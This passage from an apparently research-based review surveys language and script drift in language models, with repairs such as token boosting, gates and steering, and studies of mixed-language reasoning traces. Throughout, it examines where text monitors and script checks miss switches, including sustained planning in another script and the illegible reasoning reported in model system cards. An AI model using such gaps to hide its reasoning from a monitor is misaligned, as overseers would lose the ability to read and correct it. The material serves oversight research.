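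Beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable, reduced stray words further, but the cross-lingual line-level pass rate fell from 74.1% with one candidate to 68.4% with ten. That fall is hard to interpret because beam search with one candidate is identical to greedy decoding, yet the paper reports 68.1% for greedy decoding. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm. Four-bit weights lowered the monolingual line-level pass rate of the larger Command R+ from 99.3% to 98.8%, with the biggest loss in Indonesian.

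### When the wrong language is the model's first choice

Greedy decoding fails when the most probable token is in the wrong language, which is common in some models. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's confusion points in translation and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable 56.74% of the time, so greedy decoding reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time.

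Part of the reason may be how models score tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, e, and its score is the product of that vector with the model's current internal state, h:

score = |h| × |e| × cos(angle between h and e)

A token with a long vector can score highly even if the vector's direction fits the context less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.1% of tokens from low-resource languages. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vector length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have many long vectors. The explanation also fits some models poorly. In the open model GPT-OSS, no Chinese or Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, yet the model put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

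Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when asked in another language. They used fastText to find the confusion point in each faulty answer, where it switches to the wrong language, and replaced the token there with the one that a multilingual-tuned version of the model produced for the same prompt. This raised the line-level pass rate, the share of answers with no line in the wrong language, from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version itself. The replacement presumably helps because a model tends to continue in the language of the text it has already written. The gain was larger in Italian (34% to 86%) than in Korean (23% to 45%).

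Nie and colleagues next examined the model's internal predictions just before a switch. A language model computes each token in a series of layers. They used TunedLens, which estimates the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. English tokens dominated the top ten predictions in the early and middle layers, whether or not the answer went wrong. The expected language overtook English in the last few layers in correct answers, but not before a confusion point.

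The contrast in the last layers is partly true by definition, since a model about to write an English word must favour English by the end. The finding about the middle layers is more informative. Llama 3 8B predicts English there even when it goes on to write a correct Arabic or Chinese word, so when the final conversion fails, the output stays in English.

The researchers then tried to repair the conversion. They scored each neuron (there are 14,336 per layer) by how much it raised the probability of the token at the confusion point. The highest-scoring neurons clustered in the final layers. Setting the 100 neurons that most often scored highly to zero left the share of lines in the expected language at about 36%, but choosing 100 whose scores were much lower in the multilingual version raised it to 77.8%.

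The edit had modest side effects. Accuracy on a sentiment test barely changed, and accuracy on a logical inference test fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, although in Vietnamese it fell from 46% to 37%. Nie and colleagues consider the edit as good as multilingual tuning for most languages. That seems too favorable, because the tuned version writes 98.0% of lines in the right language, while the edited model writes only 40.3% correctly in Korean. Finding the right neurons also requires a multilingual version of the model for comparison, and a developer who has one could use it instead of the edited model.

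The last layers may matter less in other models. Srivastav (2026, *Steering the Language Axis*) tested seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages and each layer, the method finds a direction in the model's internal states that separates sentences in one language from their translations in the other. It then adds a multiple of this direction to the states while the model writes. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a large shift towards Chinese at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese. An equally large shift in a random direction made 2.7% of them Chinese, so disturbing the states does not by itself explain the effect.

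The layers where steering worked best varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. In pairs that included English, steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, which fits the idea that these models default to English. This pattern did not hold consistently for Chinese and Spanish. Strong steering in late layers often made the models repeat themselves. Srivastav shows that an internal direction can set the language of an answer, but the experiment induced switches deliberately, so natural drift may have a different cause.

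### How training changes the kind of drift

Training data explain much of why some models default to English and others don't. Marchisio and colleagues started from Command R Base, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on example answers that were either all English or 10% multilingual. They then added preference tuning, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, using data that were either all English or half multilingual. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

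| Tuning of Command R Base | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines | Cross-lingual, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| English examples | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| English examples and preferences | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| 10% multilingual examples | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual examples and preferences | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

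Training on English examples alone made the model more likely to answer other languages in English, and including a small share of multilingual examples almost eliminated the problem. The same cause probably explains Llama 3's failures. On six languages, its 70B base model had a line-level pass rate of 94.7%, compared with 12.1% for the instruction-tuned version. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, multilingual examples did no better than English ones (line-level pass rates of 78.2% and 78.3%). Marchisio and colleagues suggest that success in this case depends on learning to follow English instructions, which English data can teach.

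Tuning had the opposite effect at the word level. The untuned model wrote the fewest stray words in other languages, and each round of preference tuning added more, even with multilingual data. Training that brings whole answers into the right language can therefore leave more of them with a few words in the wrong one.

Oh and colleagues counted characters from scripts that did not belong in the answer and found a similar rise in newer models. On Korean prompts with English phrases, the base version of OLMo produced such characters in 0.24% of responses. The rate was 1.88% after fine-tuning on examples, 7.77% after preference tuning and 10.25% in the final version, which had also undergone reinforcement learning. In the Qwen family, the rate was 0.24% for the base model, 2.00% for an instruction-tuned model and 9.42% for the reasoning model QwQ. When English was the main language, the increase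 was smaller, from 0.38% to 3.45% for OLMo and from 0.26% to 0.51% for Qwen.

The versions differ in several ways at once, possibly including the length of their answers, and no experiment has isolated the training step responsible for the intrusions. Still, Marchisio and colleagues found more stray English after preference tuning in a different model family, using a different test. More training therefore may not eliminate intrusions.

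Post-training also affects which language a model chooses for a mixed prompt. Oh and colleagues compared versions of Qwen and OLMo and found that tuned models answered in Korean more often than base models, even when English was the expected language. Versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly returned to English. In at least these two families, the preference for the non-English language seems to come partly from tuning.

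If tuning created the preference, more tuning might remove it. Oh and colleagues built 1,079 preference pairs from prompts that mix Korean and English, each with one answer in the prompt's main language and one in the other language. They trained OLMo 3.1 to prefer the answer in the main language. On English prompts with Korean phrases, the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 66.3%. The gain was larger on English prompts with Chinese phrases (32.5% to 49.1%), although the training pairs contained no Chinese.

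The training included no prompts that pair an instruction in one language with a text in another, and results on these were mixed. With Korean instructions and English texts, the pass rate rose from 77.8% to 84.0%. With English instructions and Korean texts, it fell from 47.9% to 43.8%. The model evidently learned something general from about a thousand examples, but it still answered a third of the simple English prompts in the wrong language. The pass rate depends on the language of most sentences in an answer, so it cannot show whether the extra training produced more stray characters.

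### Repairs, and the cases they leave

The easiest fix is a better prompt. Five worked examples raised Command R Base's cross-lingual line-level pass rate from 20.9% with a simple question-and-answer format to 95.0%. But the examples were in languages other than the one the model had to write, which can mislead it. A single example raised the finished Command R's cross-lingual score from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered its monolingual score from 98.6% to 68.3%. Naming the expected language is safer. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Llama 3 8B wrote 98.9% of its Chinese summaries in the wrong language when the prompt didn't name one and 9.1% when it did. Even with the language named, 27.3% of its Korean summaries were in the wrong language.

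Other repairs change the token scores at each step. Token boosting adds a constant, α, to the score of every token in the expected script, which multiplies the odds of that script by e^α at a temperature of 1. The relative odds among the boosted tokens stay the same, so the model's choice of words within the language should suffer little. The method needs no training and had no measurable effect on speed.

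Zhang and colleagues instead built a gate. This small network uses the model's internal state to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable for the next token. If a token from an unacceptable group could be drawn, the gate blocks it. Unlike a fixed rule, the gate can allow an English product name in a Thai sentence. It permitted 86.7% of the English insertions that human annotators had judged natural.

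*TLPO* describes training that acts only at confusion points. When a response drifts, the method takes the 16 most probable tokens at the first wrong position and checks which of them lead to the wrong language. It then makes those tokens less likely and the others more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced drift by about as much, but it lowered average accuracy on other tasks from 58.4% to 50.7%, while the targeted method lowered it only to 58.1%. The researchers also tried rewarding whole responses that contained no drift, but stopped because the responses grew steadily shorter.

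The table gives the percentage of responses that drifted in tests of these three repairs. For token boosting, the "before" figures come from prompts that name the language.

| Repair and model | What counts as drift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token boosting, Llama 3 8B | Thai summary in another language | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Token boosting, Llama 3 8B | Korean summary in another language | 27.3 | 10.4 |
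| Gate, Qwen3-8B | Chinese or Japanese characters in a translation | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Gate, Qwen3-8B | Latin letters in a translation | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Training at confusion points, four models | Any foreign word except English | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Training at confusion points, four models | Any foreign word, including English | 36.7 | 22.4 |

All three repairs lower average drift, often by a large factor. But the tests used translations, summaries, exam questions, programming problems and other ordinary requests, not harmful ones or prompts written to provoke a switch. If a model drifts in 0.8% of all responses after training, and harmful responses make up less than 0.8% of traffic, every harmful response could have drifted. An operator would have to measure drift separately on the kinds of text the monitor is meant to catch.

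The gate also misses some switches. It can block only two groups of scripts, Latin and Chinese and Japanese, so it would let through the Russian characters that Oh and colleagues found in Korean answers. It cannot separate Spanish from English because they share a script. It always allows the script group of the preceding word, so the model can continue in a new script after one missed switch. It also does nothing when none of the model's likely next tokens belongs to an acceptable group. These exceptions protect ordinary writing from clumsy corrections, but they make the gate more likely to miss a confident, sustained switch, such as a whole passage of planning in Chinese. The adaptive version of token boosting makes a similar exception, because it acts only when no script is clearly the most likely.

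Steering a model's internal states avoids some of these limits because it works with languages and not scripts. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) run the same sentences through a model in many languages and average its internal states for each language. Subtracting the average for all languages from the average for one gives a vector for that language. To get a German answer to a French question, they add the German vector and subtract the French one. They report less drift across 18 languages while keeping most task performance, whereas an earlier steering method had made answers less accurate. Steering makes the wrong language less likely but does not rule it out, so it cannot guarantee the right language on unusual prompts.

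Blocking every token outside the expected script guarantees that the answer stays in that script, even for rare or adversarial prompts. However, a Korean answer could then no longer contain an English name or a line of code. The mask also doesn't control which language the model uses within a script, so a model restricted to Latin letters could still write Indonesian.

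## Experiments on the choice of script

A model can also answer in the right language but the wrong script. "Aap kaise hain" and "आप कैसे हैं" are the same Hindi question, "How are you?", in Latin and Devanagari letters. A test that checks only the language should pass both, but someone who never learned Devanagari can read only the first.

Hindi's standard script is Devanagari, but people often type the language in Latin letters, a practice called romanisation. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala et al., 2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages were romanised. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters in everyday life. Written Chinese has two standards. In the 1950s, mainland China introduced Simplified characters, which have fewer strokes and sometimes replace several older characters with one, while Taiwan kept the Traditional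 characters.

Script matters to overseers because a model that reads a language well in one script may read it less well in another. *Script Gap* (2025) compares how accurately five language models assess health messages in native and Latin script. For identical content, the average F1 score was 5.4 points lower in Latin script. Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026), in *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, gave models the same picture puzzles in three Punjabi scripts. GPT-4o solved 90.9% in Gurmukhi, 86.7% in Shahmukhi (a form of Arabic script) and 86.9% in Latin letters, but it solved only 78.1% of the puzzles in all three scripts.

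*VakyArth* (2026) tested everyday language understanding in four Indian languages. Models averaged 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters, but the native script was not always easier: Command A did slightly worse on Malayalam in its native script than in Latin letters. None of these tasks involved monitoring, but a monitor tested on Hindi in Devanagari may likewise have a different error rate on romanised Hindi.

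The operator can sometimes avoid the problem by converting the text before the monitor reads it. This works well for Serbian, because its Cyrillic and Latin letters correspond almost one to one. Chinese is a little harder, since one Simplified character can correspond to several Traditional ones. Romanised Hindi is harder still, because writers spell the same word in different ways.

### What a script check detects

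The simplest way to check whether text is in the expected script is to count characters. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (Rahman, 2026) defines the Script Fidelity Rate as the share of characters, excluding spaces and punctuation, that fall within the Unicode ranges of the expected script. If a Serbian answer should be in Cyrillic and 80 of its 100 characters are, its rate is 80%. The check needs no trained classifier. Rahman applied it to speech recognition, where 88 of 100 combinations of model and language scored either above 90% or below 10%. The models mostly kept to one script, whether or not it was the expected one, which makes this kind of failure easy to detect.

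However, the check can't distinguish languages that share a script, so an English answer scores 100% when the operator expects romanised Hindi. The character test in the Language Confusion Benchmark has the same limitation. A language identifier can sometimes help, but GlotLID, for example, recognises romanised versions of only some languages.

Unicode ranges are even less useful for Chinese, because Simplified and Traditional characters share the same ranges. In *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU*, Chih, Duan and Hou (2025) trained a small model to write only Traditional Chinese, but their check accepts any Chinese character. One test task was to convert Simplified text to Traditional, and a model that copied the Simplified text unchanged would have scored as well as one that converted it. They report 51% fewer characters that break their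 rule, but this figure can't reflect any change in the use of Simplified characters.

A better check would look for characters that belong to only one standard, such as 语 (Simplified) and 語 (Traditional), which both mean "language". A short text may contain none of these. Other characters belong to both standards but have different uses. In Traditional text, 后 means "empress" and 後 means "after", while in Simplified text 后 can have either meaning.

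### How models represent script

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose a script. They tested four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Aya Expanse with 8 and 32 billion. Their main data were 900 pairs of sentences in Hindi and Arabic, with each sentence written in both its native script and Latin letters.

The researchers averaged each layer's internal states over a sentence and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the sentence's script from this average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones, where the internal states for the two versions of a sentence also grew less similar. In the Aya models, the probe was accurate in most layers, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting, but their other measures again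 showed the scripts separating in the later layers.

Before the scripts separate, models seem to represent much of a sentence's meaning in a form that both scripts share. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models with 30 Serbian sentences, each written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The two versions have no tokens in common. Karne used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. On average, the two versions of a sentence shared 58% of the features active in either, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases in the same script shared about 54%, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the words did.

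A monitor that reads internal features instead of text would therefore still be affected by script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests automatically written descriptions of such features. In a late layer of Gemma 3 12B, the descriptions missed 37.3% of the time on Serbian in Cyrillic script and 27.9% of the time in Latin script.

### Switching the script from inside

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gurgurov and colleagues also tried changing the internal states. For each layer, they calculated a steering vector, v, from the average states for the two scripts:

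v = (Latin average − native average) / |Latin average − native average|

While the model wrote, they added α × v to the state at every layer to push it towards Latin script, or subtracted the same amount to push it towards the native script. The value of α sets the strength. They tested this on 70 new prompts and used GlotLID to identify the script of each answer. At a moderate strength of 0.25, switching rates were high in both directions. In one example, the model answered a Hindi question in Devanagari sensibly in romanised Hindi. Switching from Latin to native script was nearly perfect at lower strengths, while switching to Latin was less reliable.

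A vector averaged from Hindi and Arabic also worked on other languages, but the resulting script was predictable in only one direction. The vector usually turned Russian, Greek, Thai and Chinese characters into Latin letters. In reverse, it sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. It apparently separates Latin from all other scripts, so it can't be used to select a particular non-Latin script.

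To find which parts of the model choose the script, the researchers examined all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model on the same prompt in both scripts, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much this changed the odds of a native-script token. They repeated this for every head on 50 pairs of prompts. A few heads in the later layers strongly increased the odds of the native script, while no head had a comparable effect for Latin.

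The researchers then copied the outputs of the five most influential heads at once, a method called patching, while the model answered the 70 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of Hindi answers whose script changed as a result.

| Change of script | Patching at the first token only | Patching at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36 | 100 |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4 | 77 |

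Patching five random heads never changed the script, nor did patching the five least influential ones. The large difference between the two columns shows that the heads keep influencing the script as the answer grows, so the model doesn't settle it once at the start. This may help explain how a model can slip into another script halfway through a word.

Patching is useful for finding the heads but impractical for controlling the script. It requires the model's internal states from a second run on the same prompt written in the desired script. An operator who had that version of the prompt could submit it instead, because the unaltered model already answers in the script of the prompt.

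Patching can also change the language along with the script. The same heads influenced script in most of the other languages the researchers tried, where they used Unicode ranges to identify the script. In one example, the model received a short-story request written in Marathi, which also uses Devanagari. After patching, it wrote the story in Latin letters but in Hindi. The Unicode check would count this as a success.

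### Latin as the default script

Gurgurov and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that Latin is the models' default script and that a small group of heads overrides it. When they set the outputs of the ten most influential heads to zero, 20% of the answers that should have been in Devanagari came out in Latin letters, and no answers switched from Latin letters to Devanagari. The other 80% stayed in Devanagari, so other parts of the model must also support the native script. Patching had weaker effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, possibly because script choice there depends on more than ten heads.

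Models also seem to use Latin letters as an intermediate step towards other scripts. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) call this latent romanisation in *RomanLens*. They used the logit lens, which works like TunedLens but needs no extra training. While a model translated "door" from French into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari characters did.

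The researchers counted a romanised token when its probability exceeded 0.1 in one of the last ten layers. By this measure, they found latent romanisation in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. It was occasional even in those six languages. In translation, romanised tokens appeared in a given layer at no more than about 1% of the first steps in generating a word and 20% of the last steps in most languages. When the researchers asked for the translation in Latin letters, the right tokens emerged one or two layers earlier than in native script.

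Gurgurov and colleagues found the same pattern when models converted Malayalam words into Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek letters. The models passed through Latin letters although neither the input nor the output used them. This resembles the English predictions that Nie and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, and mostly English training data could explain both. But the logit lens shows only what can be read from a layer, not whether the model needs it to produce the answer. It may also undercount native scripts, because some models split characters in those scripts into fragments that are unreadable on their own.

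### Prompts and steering in speech recognition

The choice of script also arises when speech recognition models transcribe a language that has two. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering in Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models. The prompt was a short sentence in the desired script ("This is a Serbian sentence"), which served as an example rather than an instruction. For steering, they calculated vectors from only ten recordings per script. The table gives the results for Serbian in Cyrillic, where 1 means the transcript matches the reference exactly.

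| Whisper model | No prompt | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Small | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Large-v2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Prompting hardly affected the smallest model, although steering shows that it could produce Cyrillic. Larger models responded much better to the prompt, but not in strict order of size. The scores also include ordinary transcription errors, so they are not rates of script failure.

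The gains were smaller for Chinese because a transcript in the wrong standard still matches many of the reference characters. Without a prompt, Whisper large scored 0.93 against Simplified references and 0.65 against Traditional ones. A prompt in Traditional characters raised the Traditional score to 0.79, and steering raised it to 0.89.

Explicit instructions worked well in a newer speech model. Rahman first asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, to transcribe recordings in their original language, then repeated the test with a prompt that named the language and script. The average Script Fidelity Rate over ten languages rose from 71.2% to 97.7%. Urdu, which the model had written mostly in Devanagari under the first prompt, rose from 6.5% to 97.0%. Since the language and script were named together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

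### Whether language models obey a script instruction

Steering and patching require access to a model's internal states. Customers of commercial models don't normally have this access, so they have to rely on instructions. Gurgurov and colleagues compared their interventions with the unaltered model and with interventions on other heads, but not with a request to use the other script, so their results can't show how well such a request works.

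Sharma and colleagues gave four models 142 English questions with answers and asked them to translate both into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, using only Latin letters. The table shows how many answers contained at least one non-Latin character, out of 142 per language, and how many repeated the English original, out of 426 across all three.

| Model | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada | English copies, all languages |
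|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 broke the script rule in 0.5% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, in 12%. Some of Gemini's errors were long passages in Telugu script, while one was a single Russian word in a Telugu answer. Qwen's answers all passed the script check, but 38 were in English. A few of those may be correct, because some questions asked for help with English text. The rest are failures that a check of Unicode ranges would miss.

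The strongest models therefore followed the instruction almost every time, at least in this direction. Sharma and colleagues used essentially one prompt, which named the script, with a stricter version for Kannada. They ran it once on each question with no randomness. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators found that no model consistently kept mixed Hindi–English text in Latin letters, although people usually write it that way in casual messages.

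No published benchmark appears to run a comparable test for Serbian, or for large language models in Traditional and Simplified Chinese. Two papers come close. *Konkani LLM* (Fernandes and Patkar, 2026) asks models to convert Konkani, an Indian language, between three scripts, but its scores don't separate a wrong script from an unusual spelling, since both lower them. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) varies the Chinese script of the prompt to compare the content of the answers. An operator who needs Serbian in Cyrillic or Chinese in Traditional characters would therefore have to measure how often a model complies. For Serbian, it may be easier to accept either script and convert the text before the monitor reads it.

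## Mixed languages observed in reasoning traces

Users and developers often specify the language of a model's answer but seldom the language of its reasoning. Researchers can therefore study which languages models reason in by giving them ordinary questions and reading their reasoning traces. Two academic studies have done this on a large scale, and some developers have reported what they saw in their own models.

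### Which languages appear

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied traces from models including DeepSeek's R1 family and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The prompts covered 15 languages, 18 subject areas and seven levels of difficulty. They define language mixing as reasoning that contains tokens from languages other than the prompt's. To measure it, they labelled the language of each line with fastText and calculated the Shannon entropy of the languages' shares of lines. With natural logarithms, a trace in one language scores 0, a trace with 90% of its lines in English and 10% in Chinese scores 0.33, and an even split between the two scores 0.69. Unlike the entropy measure of Chen and colleagues, this one ignores which language was expected. If a model reasons about a Hindi question entirely in English, the trace scores 0, although someone who reads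 only Hindi could not follow it. Line-level labels also tend to miss a single Chinese word in an English line.

The prompt's language, subject and difficulty all affected how much the models mixed languages, so a rate measured on easy questions doesn't reliably predict the rate on hard ones. Latin letters and Chinese characters (Han script) dominated the traces.

Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which scripts were most prominent in the models' internal layers. The mix of scripts there closely matched the mix in the traces, and they conclude that language mixing reflects the models' own processing preferences. The match is limited evidence for this, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it processes next. A trace full of Chinese would therefore make Chinese more prominent in the internal layers, whatever caused the first switch.

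In a further experiment, they blocked all tokens outside a chosen script during decoding. Accuracy improved notably when they confined the reasoning to Latin or Han script. This fits the idea of an internal preference and suggests that, without such a constraint, models do not always reason in the script that works best for them. But the gain in accuracy does not show that the trace would be easier for a monitor to read.

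In a second, larger study, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 14,000 traces from 17 models in a corpus called CORE. The prompts came from ten datasets in 23 languages and 12 scripts, and each prompt was in a single language. English prompts seldom led to switching, so the researchers left them out of the half of the corpus they used for measurement.

English usually dominated traces that mixed languages, whatever the prompt's language family or script. The exceptions were Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, which often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese with some of the prompt's language mixed in. These three languages are unrelated to Chinese and to each other, so the result contradicts earlier findings that models tend to switch between similar languages.

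An operator could not have guessed this from the prompts. For example, a company that serves customers in Thailand might test its monitor on Thai and English, then have to read traces written mostly in Chinese. But English and Chinese together account for much of the switching in both studies, so a monitor that reads both well, along with the user's own language, would cover most of what the researchers saw.

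### What the switches are for

To describe the kinds of switching, Lin and Jurgens first had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare traces and note how their switches differed. They grouped these notes by topic with a program and then sorted the topics by hand, drawing on linguists' work on bilingual speakers. Human reviewers found Gemini's analyses plausible in 85% of a sample of 100. The resulting scheme describes each switch in three ways:

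- Function is the purpose that the switch appears to serve, such as translating or quoting.
- Form covers its size, from a single word to a whole trace, as well as how often the language changes and which language dominates.
- Coherence covers both fluency (whether the mixed text reads naturally) and accuracy (whether the foreign words have the right meaning).

Models often switched to translate the question into a language with more training data, or to quote parts of the question in the original while reasoning in another language. Bilingual people do something similar when they switch to their stronger language to fill gaps in their weaker one. These switches are fairly harmless to oversight, because a reviewer who has the question can usually work out what the quoted words refer to. A switch in the middle of a plan, as in the billing program example, would be harder to follow.

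In reasoning about Burmese questions, the mixed-language text read naturally but often used words with the wrong meaning. A reviewer who judged these traces by their fluency would trust them too much.

### Switching and correct answers

Lin and Jurgens also asked which kinds of switching accompany correct answers. They used several measures of form, and the differences matter. Suppose a 100-word trace has 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones. If the Chinese words form one block in the middle, the language changes twice in 99 steps, a density of 0.02. If they are scattered singly through the English, it changes 20 times, a density of 0.20. Balance, which depends only on the proportions of the languages, is the same in both cases. A third measure, burstiness, compares the average length (μ) of the stretches in one language with their standard deviation (σ):

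burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

It is −1 when every stretch has the same length and rises towards 1 as the lengths become more irregular.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between models, languages and questions. They later ran a similar analysis on 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The table shows how four features of the switching related to the answers.

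| Feature of the switching | CORE corpus | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate word meanings | More often correct | More often correct |
| Natural, fluent text | No clear link | Slightly less often correct |
| High density | No clear link | Less often correct |
| High burstiness | Less often correct | Slightly more often correct |

Only accurate word meanings had the same relationship with correct answers in both analyses. The link with burstiness changed direction, although the second effect was small. The analyses covered different sets of models, languages and questions, so the differing results need not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat any one pattern of switching as a sign of good or bad reasoning.

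In the later analysis, correct answers were most strongly linked to the use of English. The log odds of a correct answer were 0.65 higher when English dominated the reasoning than when the prompt's language did, equivalent to a success rate of about 66% rather than 50%. Correct answers were also more likely when the languages were more evenly balanced.

None of these links shows that switching causes a model to succeed or fail. The statistical model accounts for some questions being harder than others, but not for differences between two attempts at the same question. A model that misreads a problem may repeat the same reasoning and keep changing language, so that the error causes the switching. A model that understands a Swahili question well can translate its terms correctly and answer it, even if the translation didn't help.

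Fine-tuning gives better evidence because researchers control each model's training. Lin and Jurgens took Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained separate copies in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. They trained each copy on about a million tokens of one of six kinds of example. Two kinds were translations into English, of either general sentences or exam questions, with no reasoning. The other four contained worked reasoning in the prompt's language, in English, in a natural mixture written by a stronger model, or in a random splice of English steps and translated ones.

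Translating general sentences had the widest effect. It made the models' switches more accurate, made English more likely to dominate the reasoning, and raised accuracy by 2.26 percentage points in the four languages with the least training data (Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba). The effect on accuracy was 4.20 points greater in those languages than in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay. The two figures come from different analyses, but together they suggest that accuracy in the other three languages may have fallen slightly.

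Examples of worked reasoning changed the models' language switching very little, even when all the examples were in English. A developer who wants English traces therefore can't assume that a modest set of English examples will produce them.

Lin and Jurgens estimate that the changes in switching account for part of the gain in accuracy. This estimate is less secure than the rest of the experiment because they controlled the training but not the switching itself. Practice in translation could have improved both the switches and the answers by helping the models understand the questions. To isolate the effect of switching, researchers have to force or forbid it while a model reasons.

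### What developers report

The models in these studies mixed languages mainly when the prompt was not in English. Some recent commercial models also mix languages when reasoning in English. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex before its release in February 2026. OpenAI published Apollo's figures for the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script in the model's system card. The last column of the table converts them into the average number of such tokens in a 10,000-token trace.

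| Model | Non-Latin share | Tokens per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that of GPT-5 and 46 times that of GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha. Still, more than 99% of its reasoning tokens were in Latin script, and an English-speaking reviewer could probably follow most of a typical trace.

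How much the reviewer would miss depends on how the 55 tokens are distributed. If they were spread evenly, one would appear about every 180 tokens, and the surrounding English would often make its meaning clear. But the average would also be 55 if 95% of traces had no foreign tokens and the other 5% had 1,100 each. A language identifier would easily find those traces, but a reviewer who read only English might not understand them.

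Apollo observed that the foreign words often fit the meaning of the English sentence around them. A monitor that knows the language can therefore probably read them, and one that deletes them may lose part of the reasoning. Apollo also observed that the words are more common when the reasoning has degraded into repetitive loops, which a reviewer may already find hard to follow. Both observations are qualitative, so they don't show how many of the words fit or how much more common they are in the loops.

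Like other script checks, the count misses foreign words in Latin letters. The share of tokens also differs slightly from the share of words, because models often split words in less common scripts into several tokens. Labelling the language of every word would catch foreign words in Latin letters, but its errors would hide rare switches that a script check can measure. Lin and Jurgens's word-level labels were 93.3% accurate on a test sample, which is good for such a difficult task. At that accuracy, about 670 words in every 10,000 would have the wrong label, far more than the 55 tokens that Apollo counted.

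Anthropic has described similar behaviour in words and ratings, which cannot be compared directly with Apollo's percentages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Anthropic found unexpected language switching, which it had also seen in earlier models. In a few training environments, when the model worked for a long time, its reasoning became illegible, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to normal writing shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

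The most extreme case was a card puzzle. In most of the long attempts, the model's writing started in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract consists mainly of card symbols, arrows and clipped English, and it includes the German word "verdammt" ("damn"). A count of non-Latin letters would miss this word, but translating it would hardly help, because the English parts are just as hard to follow. Keeping every trace in English would therefore not guarantee that people could read them.

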